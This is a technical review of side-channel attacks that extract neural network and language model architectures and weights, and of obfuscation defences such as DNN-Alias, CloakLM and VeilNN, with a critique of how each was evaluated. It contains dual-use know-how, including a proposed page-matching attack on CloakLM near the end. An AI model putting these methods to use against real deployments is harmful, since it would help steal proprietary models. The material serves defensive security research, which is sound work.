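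Adding up the features is also a problem because cycles and bytes are different units. The feature with the largest values dominates the sum, so measuring traffic in kilobytes instead of bytes could change which candidate scores best. Ahmadi and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features before adding them.

### A perfect score for hitting the budget

The genetic search works like NeurObfuscator's, but it looks for the lowest value of

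$$F = \left(\sum_i s_i\right)\left(\frac{T - (1+B)\,T^*}{T^*}\right)^2 ,$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$, and $T$, $T^*$ and $B$ are again the latency, the original latency and the budget.

A candidate that exactly meets the budget scores zero, the best possible result, no matter how different its layers are. Suppose the original network takes 10 ms and the budget is 20%. Candidate A takes 12 ms and has a total spread of 80,000, so its score is 0. Candidate B takes 11.5 ms and has a spread of 40,000, which gives

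$$F_B = 40{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 100 .$$

B is faster and its kernels are twice as similar, but A gets the better score. Ahmadi and colleagues show the score falling steadily over the generations, which could happen only because the candidates get closer to the budget. An owner would do better to minimise the spread and reject any candidate that exceeds the budget, which is how Ahmadi and colleagues define the problem before they turn it into a score.

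### The 2023 results

Ahmadi and colleagues tested DNN-Alias in 2023 on an RTX 2080 Ti, using CIFAR-10 image classifiers but no transformers. They again trained the attacker's predictor only on unobfuscated networks.

On 700 other random networks obfuscated with a 20% budget, the LER ranged from 0.3 to 3.5. DNN-Alias summarises these results as 1.2, compared with 0.62 for NeurObfuscator and 0.73 for ReDLock. The 1.2 is predicted by linear regression, while the other two figures are averages, so the claim that DNN-Alias is about twice as resilient is only approximate.

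The results for VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 are more informative because they include both the actual obfuscated network and the attacker's estimate of it.

| Layer sequence compared with the original | Average LER |
|---|---|
| Inferred from the unprotected network | 0.05 |
| Inferred from the DNN-Alias network | 1.8 |
| Inferred from the DNN-Alias network, then translated by NeuroUnlock | 0.9 |
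| True sequence of the DNN-Alias network | 0.1 |

The paper's introduction gives about 2 and 1.1 instead of 1.8 and 0.9. The discrepancy in the second figure matters because only 1.1 exceeds the paper's threshold of 1. Raising the budget from 20% to 60% increased the LER before translation only from 1.7 to 1.96. At these budgets, this LER was about 2.5 times NeurObfuscator's.

An LER of 0.1 between the obfuscated network and the original is about two edits in a 20-layer network. The attacker's misreading of the trace must therefore account for at least 1.7 of the 1.8. An attacker who read the trace correctly would get about as close to the original as someone who guessed VGG-11 for a VGG-13. Ahmadi and colleagues present the 0.1 as a strength, since small changes add little latency. But the protection then depends on the attacker using a predictor that wasn't trained on obfuscated networks,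 and an adaptive attacker would include them in the training data.

A high LER is also a strange result for layers that look alike. An attacker who saw 20 identical kernels could label each one a convolution, the most common type. That guess would have the right length and many correct entries, so its LER would be well below 1. To reach 1.8, the predictor had to output a sequence at least 1.8 times as long as the original. The extra layers suggest that it handled unfamiliar traces badly.

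The latency figures cast some doubt on the 0.1. Ahmadi and colleagues report a latency of about 1.4 times the original, which matches the average of the two budgets. In Li and colleagues' single-layer tests, even skipping, the slowest of the three changes, added 70% to 130% to one layer's time. Two such changes in a 20-layer network would normally add about 10% to the total, not 40%. Either the search altered unusually large layers, or the 0.1 leaves out some of the changes, in which case less of the 1.8 is misreading. Ahmadi and colleagues also report 13% more reading, 40% more writing and 25% less computation time. The drop in computation time is hard to reconcile with higher latency, unless it is an average over more, shorter kernels.

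### Whether NeuroUnlock had seen DNN-Alias before

In 2022, Ahmadi and colleagues trained NeuroUnlock's translator on networks obfuscated with NeurObfuscator. When they used NeuroUnlock to attack DNN-Alias the next year, they didn't say whether they had retrained the translator on DNN-Alias networks. The claim that DNN-Alias resists NeuroUnlock depends on whether they did. If they reused the 2022 translator, the 0.9 shows only how well it works against a tool it wasn't trained to reverse, though it still halved the error.

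The DNN-Alias paper compares the 0.9 with 0.31 for NeurObfuscator, the same average as in the 2022 paper, and concludes that DNN-Alias is about three times as robust. The comparison would be fair only if the translator had trained on each tool's output. A fuller test would retrain the trace reader too. If the true obfuscated networks are within 0.1 of the originals, the translator would have little to correct in a good trace reader's output.

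The adversarial-example test gives no sign of a threefold advantage. The target was VGG-11 again.

| Substitute used against VGG-11 | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Inferred from the unprotected network | 98% |
| Inferred from the DNN-Alias network | 0.2% |
| DNN-Alias network recovered by NeuroUnlock | 51% |
| NeurObfuscator network recovered by NeuroUnlock (2022) | 51.7% |
| ReDLock network recovered by NeuroUnlock (2022) | 40% |
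| ResNet-34, a public network | 88% |

By this measure, DNN-Alias protected VGG-11 no better than NeurObfuscator and slightly worse than ReDLock. Like NeurObfuscator's 0.3%, the 0.2% is weak evidence because the inferred architecture never learned to classify images. After NeuroUnlock repaired the architecture, it trained to within about 10% of the original's accuracy and took about eight epochs longer.

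### Small spread, separable layers

Even a perfect search for the lowest standard deviation wouldn't guarantee that the layers look alike. Suppose an owner balances the invented network until two convolutions take 20.0 microseconds each and two pooling layers take 20.2. The standard deviation across layers has then fallen by 99%, to 0.12 microseconds. But if each kernel's time varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 microseconds, an attacker can label everything below 20.1 a convolution and everything above it a pooling layer. That cut-off is five standard deviations from each group's mean, so if the noise is normally distributed, the attacker would mislabel fewer than one kernel in a million.

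A large spread in kernel times can also be harmless. If each kernel's time were a random number between 10 and 30 microseconds, unrelated to its layer, the standard deviation would be about 5.8 microseconds, but an observer could learn nothing about layer types from the times. A trace's security depends on how large the differences are relative to the noise and whether they are related to the architecture, and the standard deviation across kernels doesn't measure either.

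Giving layers equal averages isn't enough to hide them either. A convolution might take 20 microseconds in every run, while a pooling layer takes 15 when its data is in the cache and 25 when it isn't. If these are equally common, both layers average 20, yet an observer can tell them apart from a single run. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, show the same weakness in a standard test for side-channel leakage, which compares the average measurements from two groups of runs. They studied a small network on an embedded device that shuffled the order of its calculations. A test that compared the whole distribution of measurements found leaks that the standard test missed. Using measurements from two of the moments it identified, they recovered one byte of a secret weight. They targeted the weights rather than the architecture, but the statistical problem is the same.

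Features can also leak in combination. Suppose a convolution's time and memory traffic are either both high or both low, while a pooling layer has one high and the other low. If every case is equally common, an attacker can't distinguish the two layers from either feature alone but always can from both together. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes this effect in power measurements, where one moment in a trace can be uninformative until the attacker combines it with another. DNN-Alias adds up the spread of each feature separately, so it can't detect this kind of leak.

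### What mutual information would capture

Mutual information is a better measure of what an attacker can learn. If $A$ is the original architecture and $X$ is the trace, it is

$$I(A;X) = H(A) - H(A \mid X) .$$

$H(A)$ is the attacker's uncertainty, in bits, about the architecture before seeing the trace. $H(A \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely architectures, the attacker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the trace always rules out two of them, 1 bit remains, so the trace leaks 1 bit.

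The same calculation works for a single layer. In the example with 20.0 and 20.2 microseconds, a kernel is equally likely to be a convolution or a pooling layer, so the uncertainty is 1 bit and the trace leaks practically all of it. When the times are random and unrelated to the layer, the trace leaks nothing. Zero mutual information means the trace and the architecture are statistically independent, so no predictor can beat a guess based on how common each architecture is.

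Mutual information is hard to calculate for a real network, because a trace contains hundreds of numbers and there are an enormous number of possible architectures. But an owner can find a lower limit by attacking the network. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* explains that most attacks of this type train a model to estimate the probability of each secret from a trace. If the model assigns probability $q(A \mid X)$ to the true architecture, then

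$$I(A;X) \ge H(A) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(A \mid X)\right] ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many networks. A better attacker raises this limit. A weak one, such as a predictor trained only on ordinary networks, may give a limit near zero or below it, which proves nothing. An owner therefore needs an adaptive attacker even to measure the leakage.

The result also depends on which architectures the attacker considers plausible. Shrivastava and Sarangi account for this in NeuroPlug, their design for a new chip. They calculate how many possibilities remain given the added noise and what the attacker already knows about networks, and they check the design with information-theoretic tests.

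### The kernel count and the total time

Balancing doesn't hide the number of kernels or their total running time, and it can make the number easier to find. If every kernel takes 20 microseconds and the whole network takes 400, an attacker who knows the time per kernel can work out that there are 20 without seeing the boundaries between them.

Total time is useful to an attacker even without balancing. Duddu and colleagues tested image classifiers on CPUs in 2018 and found that total time grew linearly with the number of layers, both in plain stacks and in networks with skip connections. For an obfuscated network, the attacker learns from the total time how many kernels run, including any the owner has added. If the owner has changed only a tenth of the layers, the attacker can still use that count to tell a ResNet-20 from a ResNet-32.

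### Constant-time code

Cryptographers face a similar problem with secret keys. Their main defence in software is constant-time programming, as *Empirical Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities Causing Timing Side Channels* (2023) explains. The traditional rule, set out in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020), has three conditions. The secret must not affect which instructions run, which memory addresses they access, or the inputs to any instruction whose speed depends on its inputs. For example, if a secret bit $b$ decides between the results $u$ and $v$, the program can compute both and return

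$$b\,u + (1-b)\,v ,$$

so the same instructions run whether $b$ is 0 or 1.

DNN-Alias makes the layers within one network resemble each other. A constant-time program, by contrast, can mix fast and slow steps, as long as their sequence is the same for every possible key. Applied to neural networks, the constant-time rule would require different networks to produce the same trace, but the layers within each network could still differ.

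The rule is harder to apply to an architecture than to a key, because a key is data that a public program processes, while an architecture determines which program runs. Code that runs the same kernels for every image can satisfy the rule for the image and still expose the architecture completely. To protect the architecture, the owner has to choose a public set of possible networks and make them all run the same way.

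An implementation would also need careful checking. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) lists cache behaviour, variable-speed instructions and processor features such as speculative execution among the possible sources of timing leaks. Even prominent cryptographic code that experts believed to be constant-time has leaked, according to *Empirical Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities Causing Timing Side Channels*.

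### How much full padding would cost

The most direct way to hide both the size and the number of layers is to make every kernel as large as the largest, then add dummy kernels up to a fixed count. If the original kernels take times $t_i$, the largest takes $t_{\max}$ and the fixed count is $N_{\max}$, the running time is multiplied by

$$\frac{N_{\max}\, t_{\max}}{\sum_i t_i} .$$

In the invented network, whose four kernels take 40, 20, 20 and 8 microseconds, padding every kernel to 40 microseconds increases the total from 88 to 160, a rise of 82%. To also hide the number of kernels among networks of up to six, the owner would have to run six 40-microsecond kernels, which take 240 microseconds, or 2.7 times the original total. The owner would also have to equalise memory traffic, which could add more time.

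Giving different networks the same trace can take much less extra work. The four standard VGG networks differ only in how many 3 × 3 convolutions they have at each stage. An owner can turn a VGG-11, VGG-13 or VGG-16 into a VGG-19 by inserting identity convolutions after existing ReLUs. The table uses the earlier formula for multiplications, with images 224 pixels wide and 1,000 classes, and counts only convolutions and fully connected layers.

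| Original network | Multiplications (billions) | Multiplied by, to match VGG-19 | Multiplied by, for 19 layers all as large as the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| VGG-13 | 11.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| VGG-16 | 15.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| VGG-19 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Making VGG-16 match VGG-19 takes 27% more multiplications, while equalising every layer takes 127% more. If the GPU uses the same schedules and doesn't skip zeros, all four networks in the family run the same kernels on the same amounts of data. An observer can therefore identify the family but not the specific network, even after a million runs or with full knowledge of the defence. DNN-Alias can't guarantee this at any standard deviation above zero.

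The smallest networks need the most extra work, and running time may not grow in exact proportion to the number of multiplications. The guarantee also covers only a choice between four public designs. An owner with a new architecture would need a larger set that includes it, and a more varied set requires more padding for every member. A thief who reads the trace still gets VGG-19, which is a good network to train.

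## Large language models: CloakLM and what has been tested on transformers

Like the VGG networks, language models often come in families whose larger versions repeat the same block more times. Each block of a transformer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward part, or MLP. An attacker who knows this has little to learn from the layer sequence. The remaining secrets are the number of blocks, their width, and the number of attention heads (parallel units that each compare tokens in their own way) in each block. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that some of these numbers can leak through signals much coarser than the kernel traces used against image classifiers.

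### Power and temperature readings

A program on an NVIDIA GPU can normally read the chip's power draw and temperature without administrator rights. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify transformers. They took a reading about every 140 milliseconds for two minutes while an A40, a data-centre GPU, ran one model continuously. Thousands of kernels run between readings, so the readings can't show individual layers. Instead, a small neural network learned what each model's power and temperature curves looked like.

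| What the attacker identified | Number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per block, in nine custom language models | 4 | 100% |
| Number of layers, in custom models with 16 heads | 4 | 96% |
| Family of a public language model | 4 | 89% |
| Which of four T5 models | 4 | 100% |
| Which of two Meta models | 2 | 100% |
| Family of a public vision transformer | 4 | 85% |

The predictor was tested on the same models it had trained on, so the attack is fingerprinting, as in *InferNet*, not the reconstruction of an unknown design. The 100% result for Meta's models came from distinguishing a 600-million-parameter model from one with 1.3 billion. For the T5 models, the predictor was supposed to identify the number of heads, but most of these models also differ in depth and width, so overall size could explain the result. The public language models were built for translation and similar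 tasks, not chat, and had at most about 3 billion parameters.

An attacker who recognises a public model can download it. The readings would be more useful against a private model, but the predictor could only name the most similar model on its list. Chaudhuri and colleagues also used the leaked numbers to build substitutes for two of Google's vision transformers, and adversarial examples made with these substitutes succeeded about 94% of the time. They didn't compare this with substitutes chosen without any measurement.

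The result matters most for owners who rely on partitioning, because the power and temperature sensors serve the whole chip even with Multi-Instance GPU. A tenant in one partition can therefore see the effect of a neighbour's work. The attack still identified a language model's family 89% of the time while a large matrix multiplication ran at the same time. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should turn these readings off for security-sensitive uses, including partitioned GPUs. This doesn't slow inference, so it is a better first step than obfuscation.

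### Radio emissions and timing from another GPU

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the electromagnetic emissions of an RTX 4090 GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They placed an antenna 25 cm from the GPU, then 100 cm away with glass in between. Generating a token takes one pass through the model, and the passes were clearly visible in the signal, so an observer could count the tokens. Larger batches (groups of requests processed together) made the passes longer, though not in proportion.

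The attack targets the weights and assumes the attacker has already identified the architecture. With 2 million recordings taken at 100 cm and the first seven weights in a group already known, it ranked the correct eighth weight among the top 12 of 5,106 candidates. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leak from a distance is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would stop it. The time a pass takes could still help someone who wants the architecture, because on a known GPU it roughly indicates the model's size.

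Timing attacks can also cross from one GPU to another. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), the attacker's GPU shares a memory controller in the host computer with the victim's. The victim's language model keeps part of its data in the computer's main memory, and the resulting traffic slows the attacker's transfers. The attacker infers the length of the answer and whether the model refused the request from how long the slowdown lasts. *PolicySniff* (2026) uses a shared GPU to infer the policy states of AI agents. Neither attack reveals how many blocks a model has.

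An owner can alter these signals by giving the GPU different work, but that won't always hide much. Power is energy per second, so an extra block like the others makes each token take longer without changing the power draw much. A predictor trained on networks with 24, 32 and 48 blocks would probably still predict 32 for one with 33. Widening the blocks might change the power draw more, because it affects how fully each kernel uses the GPU. Extra work also lengthens each pass in the electromagnetic signal, but an observer can still count the passes. To hide the length of an answer, the system would have to keep generating dummy tokens up to a fixed length.

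Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest preparing several pruned or retrained versions of a model and picking one at random for each inference. These versions would only approximate the original function, and an attacker who collected readings from all of them could learn to recognise the set.

### How CloakLM shuffles a model's memory

Training a leading language model costs millions of dollars, so its weights are worth far more to a thief than its architecture. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, set out to protect the weights while the model is serving users. Their attacker is outside the serving software and captures raw bytes, in one of three ways:

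- a probe on the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the rest of the computer;
- another GPU on the same high-speed network;
- another machine that copies the GPU's memory while the PCIe link is idle.

They trust the operating system, drivers and software on the serving machine. They also assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

Serving software normally makes the captured bytes easy to interpret because it loads the layers in order and places them at regular addresses. In one example, five consecutive layers start at addresses 48 apart (0x30 in hexadecimal). An attacker can use this spacing to work out the order and size of the layers, then cut the captured data into weight matrices.

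CloakLM breaks up this pattern in two steps. Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the system translates into physical locations in memory. In virtual shuffling, CloakLM loads the layers in random order and gives them scattered virtual addresses. It does this once, at start-up, because all the weights cross the PCIe link then. In physical shuffling, it moves the weights in 2 MB pages to random physical locations. The virtual addresses stay the same, so the kernels run unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of virtual address ranges that occupied contiguous physical pages fell from 91% to 2%. CloakLM can repeat the physical shuffle while the model runs.

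It also fills the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which leaves less capacity for an attacker copying data.

### What CloakLM costs and what it delays

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with three language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Virtual shuffling barely increased loading time, and physical shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Performance stayed stable with one physical shuffle every 1,500 iterations, where an iteration is one pass through the model for the current batch. More frequent shuffling slowed the system.

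Repeated shuffling may still add overhead, even if performance is stable. If each iteration takes 20 milliseconds, 1,500 iterations take 30 seconds. If a shuffle during serving takes 1.5 seconds, as it does at start-up, pausing once in that time would add 5% overhead, and requests that arrived during the pause would have to wait. An owner who is worried only about an attacker copying the memory once can shuffle once and avoid these pauses.

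The most quoted gain is that copying 48 GB took over 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. This slowdown comes from the extra PCIe traffic during loading, not from shuffling. The same traffic added about 9 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and about 36 seconds to that of the 30-billion-parameter model. The tenfold delay is useful if someone is watching for the theft, but a model may stay in memory for weeks, which leaves an attacker ample time to copy it.

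Shuffling makes the copy harder to use. Without CloakLM, Jain and colleagues reconstructed models of up to 11 GB from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 MB in that time. Their attacker tried different orders for the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. At 2 MB per page, 64 MB is 32 pages, which can go in

$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

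different orders, so this kind of search is hopeless.

The evidence for protection against the PCIe probe is weaker. Jain and colleagues emulated the probe in software, and the victim was a small two-class convolutional classifier, not a language model. Virtual shuffling reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 0.9 to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

Confidential computing protects against some of the same threats. Jain and colleagues put its latency overhead at 10% to 20%. They also point out that NVIDIA's version encrypts PCIe traffic and restricts access to GPU memory, but doesn't encrypt the memory itself. Shuffling could therefore still help against someone who bypasses the access controls.

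CloakLM does not hide the timing of operations. A matrix multiplication reads the same number of bytes wherever its pages are, and the same kernels run in the same order. Jain and colleagues leave timing attacks out of scope, but they argue that an attacker would struggle to see the order of kernel launches because modern serving systems use CUDA Graphs, which record a series of kernels once and then replay it. However, replaying changes only how the kernels start. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) explains that the boundaries between kernels remain, as do the trips to memory between them. Anyone able to time kernels on the GPU would therefore learn as much with CloakLM as without it. CloakLM also leaves each page in place between shuffles, whereas oblivious RAM moves data after every access.

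### Function-preserving changes that suit a transformer

To disguise the number and size of the blocks, an owner has to change the work itself. Several of the changes developed for image classifiers carry over, and one becomes easier. In most current language models, a block with input $x$ computes

$$h = x + A(N_1(x)) , \qquad y = h + F(N_2(h)) ,$$

where $A$ is the attention part, $F$ the feed-forward part, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalisation steps. Both parts end with a matrix multiplication. If the owner inserts a new block and sets those two final matrices to zero, then $h = x$ and $y = x$, whatever the other weights are. The GPU still does all the work of a normal block. This fails in older designs such as BERT, which normalise after the addition, because the dummy block would then normalise its input a second time.

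The owner can also widen the feed-forward part. Leaving out biases, a simple version multiplies by $W_{up}$, applies an activation $\varphi$ and multiplies by $W_{down}$. Extra neurons can have any incoming weights $R$ as long as their columns in $W_{down}$ are zero:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_{down} & 0 \end{bmatrix} \varphi\left( \begin{bmatrix} W_{up} \\ R \end{bmatrix} x \right) = W_{down}\, \varphi(W_{up}\, x) .$$

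This works with every activation, including the gated versions in most recent models, since zero columns cancel whatever the extra neurons produce.

Attention heads are independent until the model adds up their contributions, so the owner can run 32 heads as two groups of 16 and add the results. Splitting a single head takes more care. A head compares tokens by a dot product and then applies softmax, which turns the scores into weights that sum to one. If two smaller heads each compared only half of each vector, those weights would change. Both new heads must therefore run the full comparison, which doubles that work, but each can then handle half of the original head's values.

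The owner can also widen the whole model rather than just the feed-forward part, but this interferes with normalisation. Many language models divide each value by the root mean square across all $d$ channels. If the owner adds channels that are always zero, for a total of $d'$, the mean square falls and every normalised value grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d'/d}$. To correct this, the owner can multiply the normalisation's scale by $\sqrt{d/d'}$ and the small constant that prevents division by zero by $d/d'$.

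Inserting an identity layer with its own activation changes a transformer's output, because the usual activations, GELU and SiLU (also called swish), are not idempotent. An owner who wants more depth can use a dummy block instead.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, describe another way to insert layers, which avoids both identity and zero matrices. Their tool, VeilNN, adds parallel layers whose outputs sum to the original input. With two layers, the weights could be any matrix $R$ and $I - R$, where $I$ is the identity:

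$$xR + x(I - R) = x .$$

Neither matrix looks unusual on its own, so a compiler is less likely to remove either one. VeilNN also splits layers and merges unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues applied it to vision transformers and older image classifiers. They found that splitting layers changed the network's graph the most, and inserting layers was among the changes that altered it least. They measured the network's structure but did not measure what a side channel would reveal.

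### The cost of extra weights

When a language model generates text for a few users at a time, the GPU reads nearly all the weights from memory for every token and does very little arithmetic with each one. The time per token therefore depends mainly on how many bytes the GPU reads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks of about 218 million weights each, plus an output layer of about 525 million. The GPU therefore reads about 7.5 billion weights per token, or 15 GB at two bytes each. At 1,000 GB a second, this takes at least 15 milliseconds.

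| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Extra weights read per token |
|---|---|
| Heads run in two groups | 0% |
| One dummy block | 2.9% |
| Feed-forward parts widened by 25% | 19% |
| Eight dummy blocks | 23% |
| Whole model widened by 25% | 25% |

Widening adds a lot of running time because about four fifths of each block's weights are in the feed-forward part, and the GPU has to read the added zeros like any other weights. In Li and colleagues' 2021 test on an image classifier, widening a convolution by a quarter added only 4% to the running time. Larger batches don't help much, because they spread the reading over more users but the arithmetic still grows by about the same 19%. With very long conversations, the GPU spends more of its time reading stored results for earlier tokens, so a wider feed-forward part adds proportionally less. The proportion added by a dummy block doesn't shrink in the same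 way, because its attention part stores results of its own.

Running the heads in groups requires extra kernel launches and an addition, but no extra weights. When memory is the bottleneck, an owner could also add arithmetic on data already on the chip, which would take almost no extra time. It would therefore barely change the timing, although it might change the power draw.

A single dummy block adds 3% more reading but hides little. The observer sees 33 similar blocks and doesn't need to know which one is the dummy. If each block counts as one layer, the LER is only 1/32, or about 0.03. An attacker would also guess 32, since designers rarely choose 33. Making the model look like a plausible 40-block design requires eight dummy blocks and 23% more reading. Disguising a small model as a larger member of its family would protect it in the same way as turning VGG-16 into VGG-19, but family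 members usually differ in width as well as depth, so the total extra reading could be several times higher.

### Megakernels and batching

Developers of serving systems are also removing kernel boundaries, but for speed. *Ada-MK* (2026) describes a progression from ordinary kernel fusion to the *megakernel*, which runs an entire block as one kernel that stays on the GPU. Some megakernels cover the whole model. According to *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026), generating a token then takes a single launch with no kernel boundaries inside it. Work from different layers can also overlap, because the GPU loads the weights for one operation while computing another.

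This would defeat an attack like DeepSniffer in its original form, because the trace would contain only one set of measurements per token, with no sequence to decode. The trace would still show the total time and memory traffic. For a 16-bit model serving a few short requests, reading 15 GB per token would suggest about 7.5 billion weights. A probe on the memory bus would reveal more, because the GPU still has to read the weights one block at a time, in a pattern that repeats for every block.

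Megakernels don't always cover the whole model. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026) found that the fastest design used between zero and four of them, depending on the model and the batch size. They may also be impractical on Apple's GPUs. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) argues that the available software lacks features a megakernel needs, although the supporting experiment covered only one block on one chip.

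These megakernel papers are about speed, so any protection from side channels is a by-product. An owner would have to measure it by training an attacker on megakernels and seeing what it can recover from time, power and memory traffic. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* also leaves open how to prevent a megakernel and an ordinary program on the same GPU from interfering with each other, and a co-located observer would measure that interference.

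Batching makes the measurements noisier. Serving systems group requests from many users, and the number and length of those requests change from one iteration to the next. This mostly affects the attention kernels, whose work grows with the length of each conversation. The feed-forward kernels read the same weights every time, and the number of blocks never changes. An attacker who averaged over many iterations, or chose quiet periods with small batches, could probably recover the size of the feed-forward layers and the number of blocks. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested with unrelated programs running in the background, which create a different kind of noise from a changing batch.

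### Attackers who know the defence

VeilNN gives each device a different version of a model, so that adversarial examples made on one device work less well on others. Changes that preserve the model's function aren't enough, because the resulting versions all make the same mistakes. VeilNN therefore also perturbs the weights, which lowered accuracy by about 3% on average at the recommended settings. It stopped 49% of attacks across five methods.

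Zhang and colleagues call one of those methods a natural adaptive attack. It crafts adversarial examples designed to transfer between models, and VeilNN stopped 46% of them. But the attacker doesn't try to reverse the obfuscation, and that would be worth trying. In the same tests, an attacker with the original model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 46% for an attacker who had only another device's version.

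*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, from September 2026, shows how much results can change when an attack is designed for a specific defence. The existing schemes it examines disguise a model by shuffling the columns of each weight matrix, rescaling them, or adding a limited amount of noise. Shuffling and rescaling do not change any column's direction. The attacker removes the noise by comparing several disguised versions, then matches the columns to those of the public model the owner started from.

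The attack worked on five published schemes and on a combination of their methods. The models tested were BERT, a vision transformer and two small Qwen language models.

| What the attacker had | Average accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|
| The public starting model only | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by existing schemes | 90–91% |
| Undisguised weights | 91.1% |
| Weights disguised by the new scheme | 62.2% |

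The new scheme mixes rows and columns together, which destroys the directions that the attack relies on. Its 62.2%, a level that suggests complete protection, was measured with the old attack, which had not been adapted to the new scheme. The study includes no claim that the scheme is secure in general. The existing schemes had also passed their designers' tests before someone built an attack for them.

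The same idea suggests a way to attack CloakLM. Physical shuffling moves pages but doesn't alter their contents, and a 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so if the owner fine-tuned a public model, an attacker could load that public model with the same serving software, divide it into the same pages, and find the best match for each stolen page. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 7,600 pages, so this takes at most 58 million comparisons. Each comparison should need only a sample of a thousand weights per page, so one computer could easily do them all. The attack wouldn't work on a model trained from scratch, because the attacker would have no public copy to compare with. Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the architecture and tries different page orders, but not one who examines the pages' contents.
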